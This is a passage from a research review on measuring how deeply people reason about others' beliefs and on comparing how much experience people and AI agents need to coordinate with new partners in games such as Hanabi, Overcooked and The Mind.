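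Another candidate is the Tacit Communication Game, in which a sender has to show a receiver where to go using only movements on a grid. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij studied it with simulated agents in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*. However, partners who play repeatedly can settle on a code, and then they no longer need to reason about each other's beliefs.

Depths in the table are orders of theory of mind. "Separate" means that each player earns her own payoff, with no shared score or direct contest.

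| Task | Orders separated | Greatest depth | Cooperative or competitive | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing 10 items | Order 0 from a fixed rule | 0 | Mixed | Claims alternate between two numbers |
| Rock-paper-scissors, one round | 0 and 1 | 1 | Competitive | Level 3 repeats level 0 |
| Second-order false-belief story | 2 from lower orders | 2, or more in longer stories | Neither | Forgetting what Sally saw |
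| Marble Drop, three trapdoors | 0 to 2, using several layouts | 2 | Separate | Working backwards without attributing beliefs |
| 11–20 game | 0 to 8 on paper | 8, but low numbers are often guesses | Separate | High requests are a cheap bet |
| Four-player ring games | 0 to 3 | 3 | Separate | Doubts about the other players' reasoning |
| Mod game, 24 numbers | 0 to 4, as fitted by Veltman and colleagues | 4 | Competitive | Simple rules such as adding 2 |
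| Ring 11–20 | 0 to 8 | 8 | Separate | Spotting the circular pattern |
| Canteen Dilemma | Depths of shared knowledge | Depends on arrival time | Cooperative | Optimism about the partner |
| Tacit Communication Game | None from a single move | Not established | Cooperative | Codes learned through practice |
| Total score in Hanabi or Overcooked | None | None | Cooperative | Planning and conventions |

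## Measuring how deeply people reason about each other

Comparing an agent's depth of reasoning with a person's requires a figure for people, and the published figures conflict. One study found that people can follow at least seven levels of recursive mind-reading, also called higher-order theory of mind. Other story tests and the ring games give about four. Economists who study guessing games and similar contests usually report one or two.

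The gap exists mainly because the tests require different abilities. In some, people judge whether a description of nested beliefs fits a story. In others, they have to work out the nested beliefs themselves. In games, they also have to decide whether to act on those beliefs, when the other player may not have reasoned as far. Different ways of counting do not explain the gap. Converting the results to the scale used here widens it, because the ring games' four becomes three and the guessing games' one or two becomes zero or one.

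### Following a nesting that someone else describes

Most of the high figures come from story tests in a tradition that began in 1998 with the Imposing Memory Task, developed by Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall. Participants hear stories about people with complicated relationships, then judge statements about what the characters think and want, nested to different depths, along with control statements about the facts. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reports that accuracy in the 1998 study fell from 85% with four levels of nesting to below 50% with five, while accuracy on the control questions stayed above 90% up to six levels. In 2007 Stiller and Dunbar extended the test to eight levels and found that the level at which people failed varied, with an average of four.

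O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, checked the 50 questions about mental states in one version of the test and found faults in many of them. Thirteen broke a long chain of mental states into shorter ones. For example, a participant can check a supposedly fourth-order question about what Simon imagined about the marriage wishes of Betty, Edward and Jim as three separate claims, none deeper than second-order. The story didn't contain the answers to another seven. One was whether Henry wanted to play a trick, when the story gives only Sam's suspicion that he did. Broken chains make people's reasoning look deeper than it is and unanswerable questions make it look shallower, so the average of four could be too high or too low.

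O'Grady and colleagues then wrote four new stories, each with seven levels of nested mental states and seven levels of some other nesting, such as possession. They showed the stories to 66 students in Edinburgh, either as acted scenes or as a narration. For each question, the students watched two short follow-up videos that differed in a single mental state and picked the one that fitted the story. In one fourth-order question, Bernard feels that Elaine hasn't got to know him well enough to go out with him, Elaine has realised this, and the students had to choose whether Stephen is aware that she has. The students were right about 90% of the time, and their accuracy did not drop significantly between the first order and the seventh, though their confidence did. Because each question had two options, someone who knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 90% on average.

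Jones and colleagues suspected that seeing both options made the task easier, because a participant could assume that whatever the two had in common was true. They repeated the test in writing with 117 students. Some chose between two options as before, while others saw one statement and judged whether it fitted the story. The first group scored 85% and the second 81%, and both did better than chance at all seven levels. Comparing the options therefore explains little of the high scores. Accuracy fell with depth this time, so the steady accuracy in the original study may not be typical.

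### Working out a nested belief

In all these tests, participants are given the nested belief and don't have to work it out themselves. In *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) noticed that people could often answer correctly without following the whole chain of beliefs. They took a ninth-order statement from an earlier test and shortened it in 16 ways, starting from either end. Fourteen of the shortened versions had the same answer as the full statement, "false". More than half of the questions in that test and in the one by O'Grady and colleagues had similar problems.

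Wilson and colleagues wrote stories in which most shortcuts lead to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. As a trick, his sister Mary moves it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. Mary does not see the wind blow it under the car, and Mum goes inside. Dad tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, but on the way Gran suggests Mum's study. Mary then meets Peter, and together they press the drawing in a book in the living room. After Mary leaves, Peter tells Mum about the book and says he has since hidden the drawing in his bedroom. The participant has to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is.

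| How much of the chain the participant follows | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran thinks | Mum's study |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | The kitchen |
| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Under the car |
| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Behind the bush |
| Peter thinks | Peter's bedroom |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | The living room |
| The whole chain | The box |

Peter never learned about the trick, and he told Mum about the later moves only after Mary had left. As far as he knows, Mary still believes that Mum thinks everyone has the box in mind. Participants chose from all seven places, so a random guess would be right 14% of the time. Following three or four links from Peter's end also leads to the box, so the test can still slightly overestimate how deeply people reason.

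In the first experiment, 66 people answered fifth-order questions about two of the older stories and two new ones, with the text in front of them. They got 80% right on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, and a $4 bonus for a perfect score made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 30 people who saw only the new stories got 15% right. Another 30 got 45% right after the experimenters offered a £10 bonus, encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper, and led them through the first four orders before the fifth. These changes were made together, so their effects can't be separated. Even with the help, most participants answered correctly on both stories only at the first and second orders.

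The low scores may partly reflect the amount of detail to keep track of. The new stories have five characters instead of four, and one of them is over 150 words longer than the rest. Adults also made mistakes on the second-order questions, although many children of five or six pass second-order tests with simpler stories. Wilson and colleagues give a formula for the number of nested beliefs that are possible at order R with A people and L places:

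AL × (AL - L)^(R-1)

Five people and seven places give 980 possibilities at the second order and about 21.5 million at the fifth. No reader goes through them all, because the story excludes most of them. But each extra character or hiding place adds far more possibilities at the fifth order than at the second, so the 17% applies to stories with roughly this many characters and places.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning about beliefs gets much harder after the second order. In *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, participants understood second-order false beliefs significantly better than third-order ones.

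### Choosing when the other player may not reason as far

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, they will average 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, then 15, and so on down to 0. On a first attempt, groups usually average between 20 and 35.

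Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, estimated depth from such results. In their model, a player who takes k steps responds to a mixture of players who take fewer steps, and the share of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^-τ × τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. Across 24 sets of results from the guessing game, the median estimate of τ was 1.61, and values between 1 and 2 fitted nearly 100 games of various kinds.

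The number of steps attributed to a guess depends on the model. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ at 1.61, a two-step player thinks that 38% of the others guess at random and 62% take one step. She expects an average of about 40 and guesses 26. A three-step player guesses 24 and a four-step player 22. A guess of 22 therefore counts as four steps in this model but two in the level-k model.

The table compares this estimate with the choices of the 108 students who played Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game, and with the results of the ring games. Kneeland reported that 93% of participants chose rationally, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% held second-order beliefs of this kind and 22% held third-order ones. These figures are cumulative, so the last column gives the differences between them.

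| Order of reasoning | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.61 | 11–20 game | Ring games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6% | 7% |
| 0 | 32% | 12% | 22% |
| 1 | 26% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 14% | 32% | 22% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 20% | 22% |

The level of four that people quote from the ring games is the deepest those games could detect, and about a fifth of participants reached it. The typical participant was a first-order reasoner. The 11–20 column probably overstates depth, because many players in its bottom row said they had guessed.

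Camerer and colleagues offer two explanations for shallow play. Some people may be unable to reason further, and others may doubt that their opponents will. If a group averages 30, the winning number is 20, so a player who reasons all the way to 0 and picks it will probably lose. The ring games of Chen and colleagues support the second explanation, because people reasoned more deeply when they knew their opponents were fully rational computers.

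A two-player version of the guessing game shows that doubt about others cannot be the whole explanation. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If one picks 0 and the other 100, for example, the target is 33, which is closer to 0. So picking 0 is safe whatever the other player thinks. The model predicts that everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning, about 80% of people, will pick 0, but in experiments far fewer do. Those who pick a higher number have misjudged how the game works, whatever they believe about their opponent. The same mistake may explain some of the low reasoning depths that researchers find in guessing games.

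Repetition can make people seem to reason more deeply than they do. When the same group plays the guessing game several times, the average approaches 0. Wilson and colleagues point out that a player would need at least 12 steps of reasoning to get from 100 to below 1 in a single round. But a player who knows that the last average was 30 can expect the others to aim for 20 this time, and pick 13. By reasoning only this far in each round, players can reach a number after a few rounds that would take very deep reasoning to reach in one.

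### Playing against opponents of known order

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (*The Social Bayesian Brain*, 2014) tested whether people reason more deeply when they believe they are facing another mind. In each round, participants had 1.3 seconds to choose one of two options and then saw which was correct. Half of the games looked like hide-and-seek against another person, with a wall and a tree as hiding places. The other half looked like a choice between two slot machines. Both versions used the same four programs as opponents: a random sequence that favoured one option 65% of the time, and a ToM-0, a ToM-1 and a ToM-2 agent that learned from the participant's choices and tried to evade the participant.

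Each game lasted 60 rounds, and the researchers analysed data from 26 people. Averaged over the four opponents, participants were right 51.5% of the time in hide-and-seek, finishing with 1.79 more right answers than wrong ones. With the slot machines, they were right 48.9% of the time and finished with 1.28 more wrong answers than right ones. In hide-and-seek, they beat the ToM-0 and ToM-1 agents on average and broke even with the ToM-2 agent. With the slot machines, they broke even with the ToM-0 agent and lost to the ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents.

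In this family of models, the best way to play against a ToM-1 agent is to use second-order reasoning, so the hide-and-seek scores suggest that people can reach the second order in a fast game. Extra effort probably does not explain the difference between the versions, because participants did equally well against the random sequence in both. Models with theory of mind also fitted participants' choices better than models without it, but only in hide-and-seek. Still, the margins are small, and the advantage of hide-and-seek did not grow reliably with the opponent's order.

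The same people took seven other tests, including the Imposing Memory Task, and their results did not predict their scores in the game. With 26 participants, only a strong relationship would have been detectable. But the finding is consistent with the idea that following a nested story and outwitting an opponent are separate abilities.

### What practice and training change

Some people who use first-order reasoning will switch to second-order reasoning if the game rewards it. In a 2002 experiment by Hedden and Zhang, two players took turns deciding whether to stop at one cell of a payoff table or move on to the next, much as in Marble Drop. Most participants began by assuming that the opponent looked only at her own immediate payoff, so their reasoning was first-order. When the opponent instead anticipated their next move, many gradually changed their predictions to match, though some never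 did.

Verbrugge, Meijering and colleagues (2018) tested three ways of helping people with games of this kind. They trained some participants in steps, from one-person games up to games that need second-order reasoning. They asked some to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own, and gave some a more realistic picture of the task. Only the stepwise training improved second-order play. Veltman and colleagues found that people playing the Mod game appeared to use up to fourth-order reasoning when they knew they were facing agents that used second- and third-order reasoning. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for stepwise training, because simple rules can produce some of the same strategies.

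People may be able to reason more deeply than their first attempt at an unfamiliar game suggests. If they start using second-order play after a short series of easier games, some of their earlier failures came from not noticing that the extra step was needed.

### The Canteen Dilemma

Bolander and colleagues' Canteen Dilemma moves the problem of the two hikers to a workplace. Two coworkers take buses that arrive ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen for coffee. Otherwise, both should go straight to their offices. Without talking to each other, each chooses a place and reports how certain she is that the other has chosen the same one.

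Each player starts with $10 and loses some of it every round. For a player who reports the highest certainty, meeting in the canteen costs 1 cent, both going to the office costs 2 cents, and choosing different places costs $9.21. Going to the canteen at 9:00 or later costs the same as a mismatch. Reporting less certainty makes a mismatch cheaper and a success more expensive.

| Her arrival | Partner's possible arrivals | What she knows |
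|---|---|---|
| 8:50 | 8:40 or 9:00 | She is in time, but her partner may not be |
| 8:40 | 8:30 or 8:50 | Both are in time, but her partner may not know that she is |
| 8:30 | 8:20 or 8:40 | Each knows that both are in time, but her partner may not know that she knows this |

Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one level of shared knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough for common knowledge. A player who arrives at 9:00 has to go to the office. If she arrives at 8:50, her partner may arrive at 9:00, so the office is the cautious choice. If she arrives at 8:40, her partner may arrive at 8:50 and reason the same way, so she should also choose the office. The same argument applies to every earlier bus.

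Always going to the office is the only strategy that rules out a mismatch. Suppose Agnes plans to go to the canteen if she arrives at 8:20. To be sure of matching her, Bertram must go there if he arrives at 8:30. Agnes must then go at 8:40, Bertram at 8:50 and Agnes at 9:00, which is too late. Two players who always choose the office with full certainty keep $9.80 after ten rounds. If they go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00, they can keep $9.90 at best, but each round carries a one-in-six chance of a mismatch.

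Bolander and colleagues ran the game with 680 online workers for up to 10 rounds, and with 122 students for up to 30. Most people who arrived early went to the canteen, as did about 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 and about half of those who arrived at 8:50. The online workers kept an average of $2.36, and only 46 of their 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. People learned little from losing money, and the shares going to the canteen at 8:40 and 8:50 showed no steady change from round to round.

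These choices may show that people's recursive reasoning stops early. The difference between their choices at 8:50 and 8:40 suggests that they consider whether their partner is in time, which is first-order reasoning. At 8:40, most seem to overlook that a partner who arrives at 8:50 will worry about whether they are in time. Noticing this takes second-order reasoning.

But players may also have followed the argument and rightly doubted that their partner would. If everyone who arrives at 8:30 goes to the canteen, along with half of those who arrive at 8:50, a player who arrives at 8:40 has a 75% chance of matching her partner by going to the canteen and a 25% chance by going to the office. If she reports the best level of certainty for each choice, the canteen costs her 84 cents on average and the office $1.39. The canteen was therefore the better choice at 8:40 with these partners, whether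 or not a player understood why it was unsafe. An agent that always went to the office would have done badly with them.

The participants' answers after the game are better evidence of what they understood. Bolander and colleagues asked them to imagine agreeing with their partner in advance on a time when the canteen would be safe. An agreement would remove any doubt about the partner's reasoning, but under 4% correctly answered that no safe time exists, and about three quarters chose a time from 8:30 to 8:50. This supports the view that people reason recursively only to a limited depth, although the question's wording suggests that a safe time exists, and some people may have taken "safe" to mean "safe enough".

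### Rules for a fair human baseline

To claim that an agent reasons about others at least as deeply as people do, a researcher needs to give people the same test under the same conditions. People should have the same information as the agent, in an equally usable form. A language model keeps the whole story in its input while it answers, so people should be able to reread it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, people should be allowed to take notes. Jones and colleagues excluded nine participants for taking notes, whereas Wilson and colleagues encouraged some of theirs to do so. In games, people and agents also need the same description of their partner, because people play differently when they think they are facing a person, a slot machine or a perfectly rational computer.

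Researchers also need to check that participants understood the task, because a wrong answer from someone who misread the payoffs is not evidence about her theory of mind. Wilson and colleagues checked this with simple questions about the stories, and also removed people who answered very quickly or very slowly. These rules cut their samples from 76 to 66 and from 74 to 60. Removing careless people usually raises the human average, so researchers should fix the rules in advance, apply equivalent ones to the agent's failed runs, and report results with and without exclusions.

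Participants need a reason to make an effort, and a small bonus may not be enough. Results also depend on who takes part. In the Canteen Dilemma, two groups of students who played without pay lost 83 and 98 cents per round, while online workers with real money at stake lost $1.59. Researchers reporting a human baseline should therefore state who took part, what they could earn and how much practice they had.

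Finally, researchers should report how many people reasoned at each order, as well as the average. "First-order" is a fair description of the typical ring-game player, but only about 27% of participants stopped at that order, and an agent that works with people needs to know about the others too. At 8:50 in the Canteen Dilemma, a 50% share of canteen choices could mean that everyone was choosing at random, or that half the players always went to the canteen and half never did. In the second case, an agent could learn which kind of partner it had, but more rounds would not help it predict a partner who chose at random.

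## Comparing how much experience people and agents need

An agent can match people's scores in a cooperative game and still be a poor partner, because it may have needed millions of games to reach those scores. People expect to work better with a new partner after a few games. Sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, is therefore a second measure for comparing agents with people, alongside the final score.

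To compare how much experience people and agents need, a researcher has to decide what counts as one sample, when to start counting, and how to reduce a learning curve to a single number. Any of these decisions can change which learner appears to need less experience.

### Samples, starting points and measures

A sample can be an observation, a round or a whole game. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) published records of human Hanabi games. The two-player games last about 65 turns on average, so a learner that needs a million turns needs about 15,000 games. In a real-time game, the length of a step also differs between agents and people. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that an agent in Overcooked acts ten times a second, while a person acts three or four times. A minute of play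 therefore gives the agent 600 actions to learn from and the person about 200.

A count of experience can start when a learner first plays the game or when it first plays with a particular partner. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of basketball. A beginner has to learn to dribble and shoot, but an experienced player with a new teammate only has to learn that teammate's habits and signals. Their neural network separates these two kinds of learning. One module learns the rules of the task and is used with every partner, and a small separate module learns each partner's conventions. The network multiplies the two modules' probabilities to choose an action.

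In one of their tasks, two players score only if they pull the same one of four levers. Sometimes only one lever earns points, so the shared module already favours it and a new partner makes no difference. At other times two levers earn equal points, so the shared module divides its probability between them and the agent has to learn which one its partner uses. If a study starts counting at a person's first game with a new partner but at an agent's first random move, only the agent's total includes the experience needed to learn the rules.

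A learning curve can yield several numbers. The simplest is the number of samples a learner needs to reach some threshold. Another is the slope, or how much it improves per game. Nekoei and colleagues use a third, adaptation regret, which adds up the points a learner loses while it gets used to a partner:

R_T = T × C* - (C_1 + C_2 + ... + C_T)

C* is the best score possible with that partner, and C_t is the learner's average score in game t. Suppose C* is 25. One agent scores 20 with a new partner and never improves. Another starts at 5, gains 2 points a game until it reaches 23, and stays there. Over ten games, the steady agent falls short of C* by a total of 50 points and the improving agent by 110, but from the 31st game on, the improving agent's total shortfall is smaller. If the threshold is 20 points, the steady agent needs no practice and the improving agent needs nine games, but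 if the threshold is 22, the steady agent never reaches it.

Comparisons can also mislead when some learners never reach the threshold. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares people and language models on unfamiliar games, counts the steps a player takes to first win each level. Levels that a player never wins have no count, so they are left out of the step figures. A weak player who wins only the easy levels can look quick, so readers also need to see the share of levels won.

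### What an ideal observer would need

Some partners take longer to understand than others, however good the learner. Calculating how much experience a perfect reasoner would need with a partner shows how much of the learning time is due to that partner.

As an illustration, suppose a partner belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type chooses a certain action with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The observer knows this and updates by Bayes' rule. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the observer needs evidence worth ln 19 = 2.94. On average, each observation contributes

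0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83

and 2.94 / 0.83 is about 3.5, so the observer needs about 4 observations. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, each observation contributes only 0.081, and the observer needs about 36. Both figures are slightly low, because evidence arrives in whole steps. An observer who keeps watching until the odds pass 19 to 1 takes about 5 and 37 observations on average.

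A learner that needs 40 observations to tell the second pair apart is doing nearly as well as possible, but if it also needs 40 for the first pair, it is wasting most of what it sees there. Real learners have a harder task than this observer, which knows both types in advance and only has to decide between them. A person or agent with a new partner may have to discover which types exist and how best to respond to each.

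### Adapting to new partners

Trained Hanabi agents are very far from this limit. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed a sample-limited version in which an agent may train for at most 100 million turns. At 65 turns a game, that is about 1.5 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 400 years. They chose that cap because Rainbow, a learning method of the time, could reach a decent score within it, and they urged researchers to aim for far fewer turns. Rainbow averaged 20.64 points in two-player games. Another agent trained for over 20 billion turns and averaged 22.73, slightly less than the 22.99 of SmartBot, a hand-written program.

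These totals start at first contact with the game. For adapting to a new partner, Bard and colleagues proposed allowing much less experience. The agent receives records of ten games that its future partner played with copies of itself, then plays one game with that partner. Its memory is reset before the next trial. When they paired learning agents from separate training runs without such records, the teams scored only slightly above zero.

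Nekoei and colleagues studied few-shot coordination, or cooperating with a new partner after only a few games together. They took agents trained by five methods and let each keep learning while it played with partners from other training runs, whose strategies stayed fixed. One method, off-belief learning, which keeps agents from relying on private codes, eventually reached the highest scores, but only after a huge amount of practice. With the most varied set of partners, it started level with independent Q-learning, a basic method in which each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. Independent Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games, and off-belief learning overtook it only after about 200,000.

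The paper gives the amount of practice needed as "millions of interaction samples" in one place and "millions of episodes" in another. If a sample is one turn, the second figure is about 65 times the first. Either way, no person would be willing to interact with such a partner long enough to see it improve.

The agents adapted slowly partly because they relied on the same small network adjustments that had trained them, and nothing in their training had rewarded quick adaptation. They adapted faster when Nekoei and colleagues ran fewer games in parallel, because the network then updated more often for each turn played, but this stopped helping once the games became too few and too similar. Simulated games cost almost nothing to run, so the designers of these methods had little reason to use fewer.

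Games with people are harder to get. Dizdarević and colleagues collected about 101,000 two-player games from an online Hanabi community but released only 1,858, to encourage methods that can learn from little human data. They tested the resulting agents with "human proxies", networks trained on the full collection to play like people.

| Method | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
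|---|---|---|
| Copying people's moves | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Training to partner a network that copies people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| The same method with the full collection | about 101,000 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 |

A keen player could play 1,858 games in about six months, at ten a day. The agents gained less from these games than off-belief learning gained from a good assumption about how partners behave. The "none" in the table refers only to human games, and the off-belief agent had already trained at length in simulation. The comparison also covers only two-player games and measures how well agents learn a community's habits rather than one partner's.

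An agent can adapt much faster if its designers train it to do so. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, recorded games of Overcooked in which 36 partners with different hidden preferences played with agents trained to respond well to each of them. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the best response to a partner from the last five games with that partner. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts only through the record of recent games it receives as input.

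With unfamiliar partners, this transformer agent improved during the first 15 games and then levelled off. An agent that adjusted its weights during play showed no clear improvement in 50 games. When the experimenters suddenly swapped the transformer's partner, it recovered within one to six games. It still earned only 57% of what the best response to each partner would have earned, though the next best methods earned 44%.

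This agent links patterns of play to good responses without an explicit model of the partner, so its speed is not evidence of theory of mind. The agent also depends on having similar partners in its training data. With 12 training partners instead of 36, performance fell by 24%. Wang and colleagues had 36 people play eight rounds with each of four agents, and half of them named this one the best partner. But the main results do not include how quickly people adapt to a new partner in the same kitchen, so there is no human figure to compare with the agent's 15 games.

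### Learning unfamiliar games

Several studies do measure people and agents side by side, but mostly in games without a partner. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, used ten simple video games made of coloured squares. Players were not told the rules or the goal, and had to discover them while trying to finish four levels. Within ten lives, the median participant solved nine of the ten games. (The description of the experiment gives the allowance as 15 lives, though the results use ten.)

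A model-based learner solved all ten levels. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, each written as a small program, and favours those that fit what happens in the game. It chooses actions that should either win or show which set is right. A deep reinforcement learner, which began with no model of the game, did not finish any level in ten lives.

Counting lives leaves out some of the model-based learner's work. To judge whether a candidate fits an event, the program replays the event 20 times under that candidate's rules, and it plans by simulating further moves. It needs less real experience because it uses computation instead, which is worthwhile when that experience would take a human partner's time.

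Advice can replace experience too. When players read a message from someone who had already played the game before playing it themselves, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the learner. If only one side receives written hints, the comparison therefore underestimates how much experience that side is using.

Colas and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, which never finished more than one level of any game. Newer models do far better. In *Reason to Play*, published in May 2026, people won 76% of levels, with a median of 73 steps to the first win. DeepSeek V3.2 won 87%, and the best models needed about as many steps as people did. Whether people learn new games faster than artificial agents therefore depends on the agent.

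People and agents can need similar amounts of experience but learn in different ways. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 college students play each of several games with undisclosed rules, and compared them with agents built on Claude Opus models. The students varied their play more from one attempt to the next. After a worse attempt, they set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The best students did better in games that required new strategies, while the agents did better in games that required long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

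*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), another comparison of people and language agents over repeated games, found that the agents' gains were noisier and less durable than people's. It left out chess and Go because neither people nor agents learn much about them in a few games.

### The Mind

The most direct comparison of how people and AI models adapt to a partner is Yang, Gudavalli and Hu's *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (November 2026), which used a two-player version of the card game The Mind. The cards are numbered from 1 to 100. A game has ten levels, and each player receives n cards on level n, so each handles 55 cards in a game. Together, the players must play all their cards in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. Each player sees her own cards, the cards already played and the number of cards her partner still holds. Playing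 a card while the partner holds a lower one is an error.

The only signal is how long each player waits. Suppose the last card was 20 and Agnes holds a 60. If Bertram had a 25, he would probably have played it within a few seconds. The longer he waits, the more likely his lowest card is above 60, and at some point Agnes should play. This is first-order reasoning, because she is working out what he knows about his own hand.

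Yang and colleagues paired every player with one of five programs, so that they knew the partner's strategy exactly:

- The linear partner starts by waiting half a second for every number between the last card and its own lowest card. With a 60 in hand after a 20, it waits 20 seconds.
- The Bayesian partner treats the other player's silence as evidence, and plays when it is 85% sure that it holds the lowest card.
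- The random partner decides every second, with equal probability, whether to play or wait.

The linear and Bayesian partners each came in two versions, one with a fixed tempo and one that adjusted its tempo after each play.

The study had 150 human participants, 30 for each partner. It also tested three computer-use agents, which are AI models that operate a screen as a person does. These agents, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, used the same interface as the people. Ten language models played through text. In the main version of this test, a model received a description of the game at every simulated second and answered "play" or "wait". The models played ten games with each partner.

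The best text-based models played at least as many cards correctly as people did. The computer-use agents also reached human success rates but took much longer. A Bayesian strategy best described how the larger models played, and how people played with the more complex partners. With the random partner and the fixed-tempo linear partner, people's play looked more like waiting a constant time.

Yang and colleagues measured learning by comparing the errors in the first and last thirds of each player's cards, in games with the partners that adjusted their tempo.

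| Player and partner | Errors, first third | Errors, last third | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, linear | 18.8% | 12.6% | 6.2 | 33% |
| People, Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% | 3.9 | 27% |
| GPT-6, linear | 9.5% | 9.4% | 0.1 | 1% |
| GPT-6, Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% | 2.8 | 28% |

Both human improvements were statistically significant. The partner programs' error rates changed by less than 1.5 points, so the people had adapted to the programs rather than the reverse. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 adapted only to a limited extent.

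The figures support that conclusion for the linear partner, but they are less clear for the Bayesian partner, where GPT-6's errors fell by about the same proportion as people's. GPT-6 also made fewer errors in the first third of the game than people made in the last third, and a player who starts with few errors has less room to improve. People do better when measured by slope, but GPT-6 does better when measured by adaptation regret or the time taken to reach, say, a 10% error rate.

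The amount of information GPT-6 received also complicates the comparison. These figures appear to come from its text-based version, which saw only the five most recent plays, while people could draw on everything since the first level. Five plays may be enough to judge a partner's tempo. An observer who knew the linear rule could work it out from a single play by dividing the wait by the gap between the cards. But a model that learned all it could from five plays would reach its best level almost at once and stay there, so its errors would hardly fall between the first third and the last, just like those of a model that learned nothing.

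The computer-use agents are a fairer test because they worked under the same conditions as people. They showed no clear adaptation either. Only GPT-5.6 Luna became both faster and more accurate during the game, and neither change was statistically significant. Most of the models, with or without a screen, became faster but less accurate, or slower but more accurate. With only ten games per partner, however, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

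The levels also get harder as the game goes on. The last third of a player's cards comes from levels 9 and 10, where 18 or 20 cards share the range from 1 to 100. The gaps between cards are small, so a slight misjudgement of timing is more likely to cause an error. People improved despite this, and an agent whose error rate stayed flat, such as GPT-6, may still have learned something.

The text-based models may not have tracked time as people do. Their waiting times changed when Yang and colleagues asked for a decision every half or quarter of a second instead of every second. The models seemed to respond partly to how often they had been asked, not only to how many seconds had passed. This effect was weaker in larger models.

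### What people and models bring with them

People start a new game with a lifetime of practice at working out what others think and want. Language models have been trained on a vast amount of human writing, while a reinforcement learner that begins with random moves has neither kind of experience. The number of samples a learner needs after first encountering the game therefore reflects both what it already knew and how fast it learns.

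Bard and colleagues note that complete beginners at Hanabi start hinting at playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards that a hint has only partly identified. This is an informal observation, but it suggests that people come to the game with a general habit of asking why someone chose to tell them something. The learning agents had to learn how to use hints from their effect on the score.

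Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models on Hanabi without training them on the game. The best, including 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged around 15 points out of 25, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Rainbow's averages after 100 million turns ranged from 15.26 with five players to 20.64 with two. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life. Even so, the best language models, with no recorded practice, did about as well as the five-player version of Rainbow did after more than a million games. But the models very probably had some experience of Hanabi, through discussions of it in their training data. In the study of The Mind, the models were even told in the prompt that the game was similar to one of that name.

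In the ideal-observer illustration, starting beliefs change how many observations observers need, even though they all learn from evidence in exactly the same way. To become 95% sure of the right type, an observer who starts out 90% sure of it needs about 1 observation instead of 4 in one case, and about 9 instead of 36 in the other. An observer who starts out 90% sure of the wrong type needs about 6 in the first case and 63 in the second.

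Colas and colleagues saw that prior information could help or hinder learning in their video games. A program that knew the rules in advance solved most games in its first life, so other players spent most of their lives finding out the rules. The model-based learner also had an advantage, because it described its candidate rules in the same small language in which the games were written. But when one person and one run of the learner read a false warning that green blocks were dangerous, both avoided the blocks completely for the first three attempts. Other players touched them about five times and could find out that they were harmless.

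Prior experience could be enough to explain why people need fewer games than an agent, so the difference does not show that people have a better learning method. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing an agent to work with people, who mainly wants to know how much of a partner's time it will take up. For that purpose, it does not matter where the agent's knowledge came from. A lifetime of social experience is part of what makes a person a good partner, just as training on 36 simulated cooks was part of what made the Overcooked agent one.

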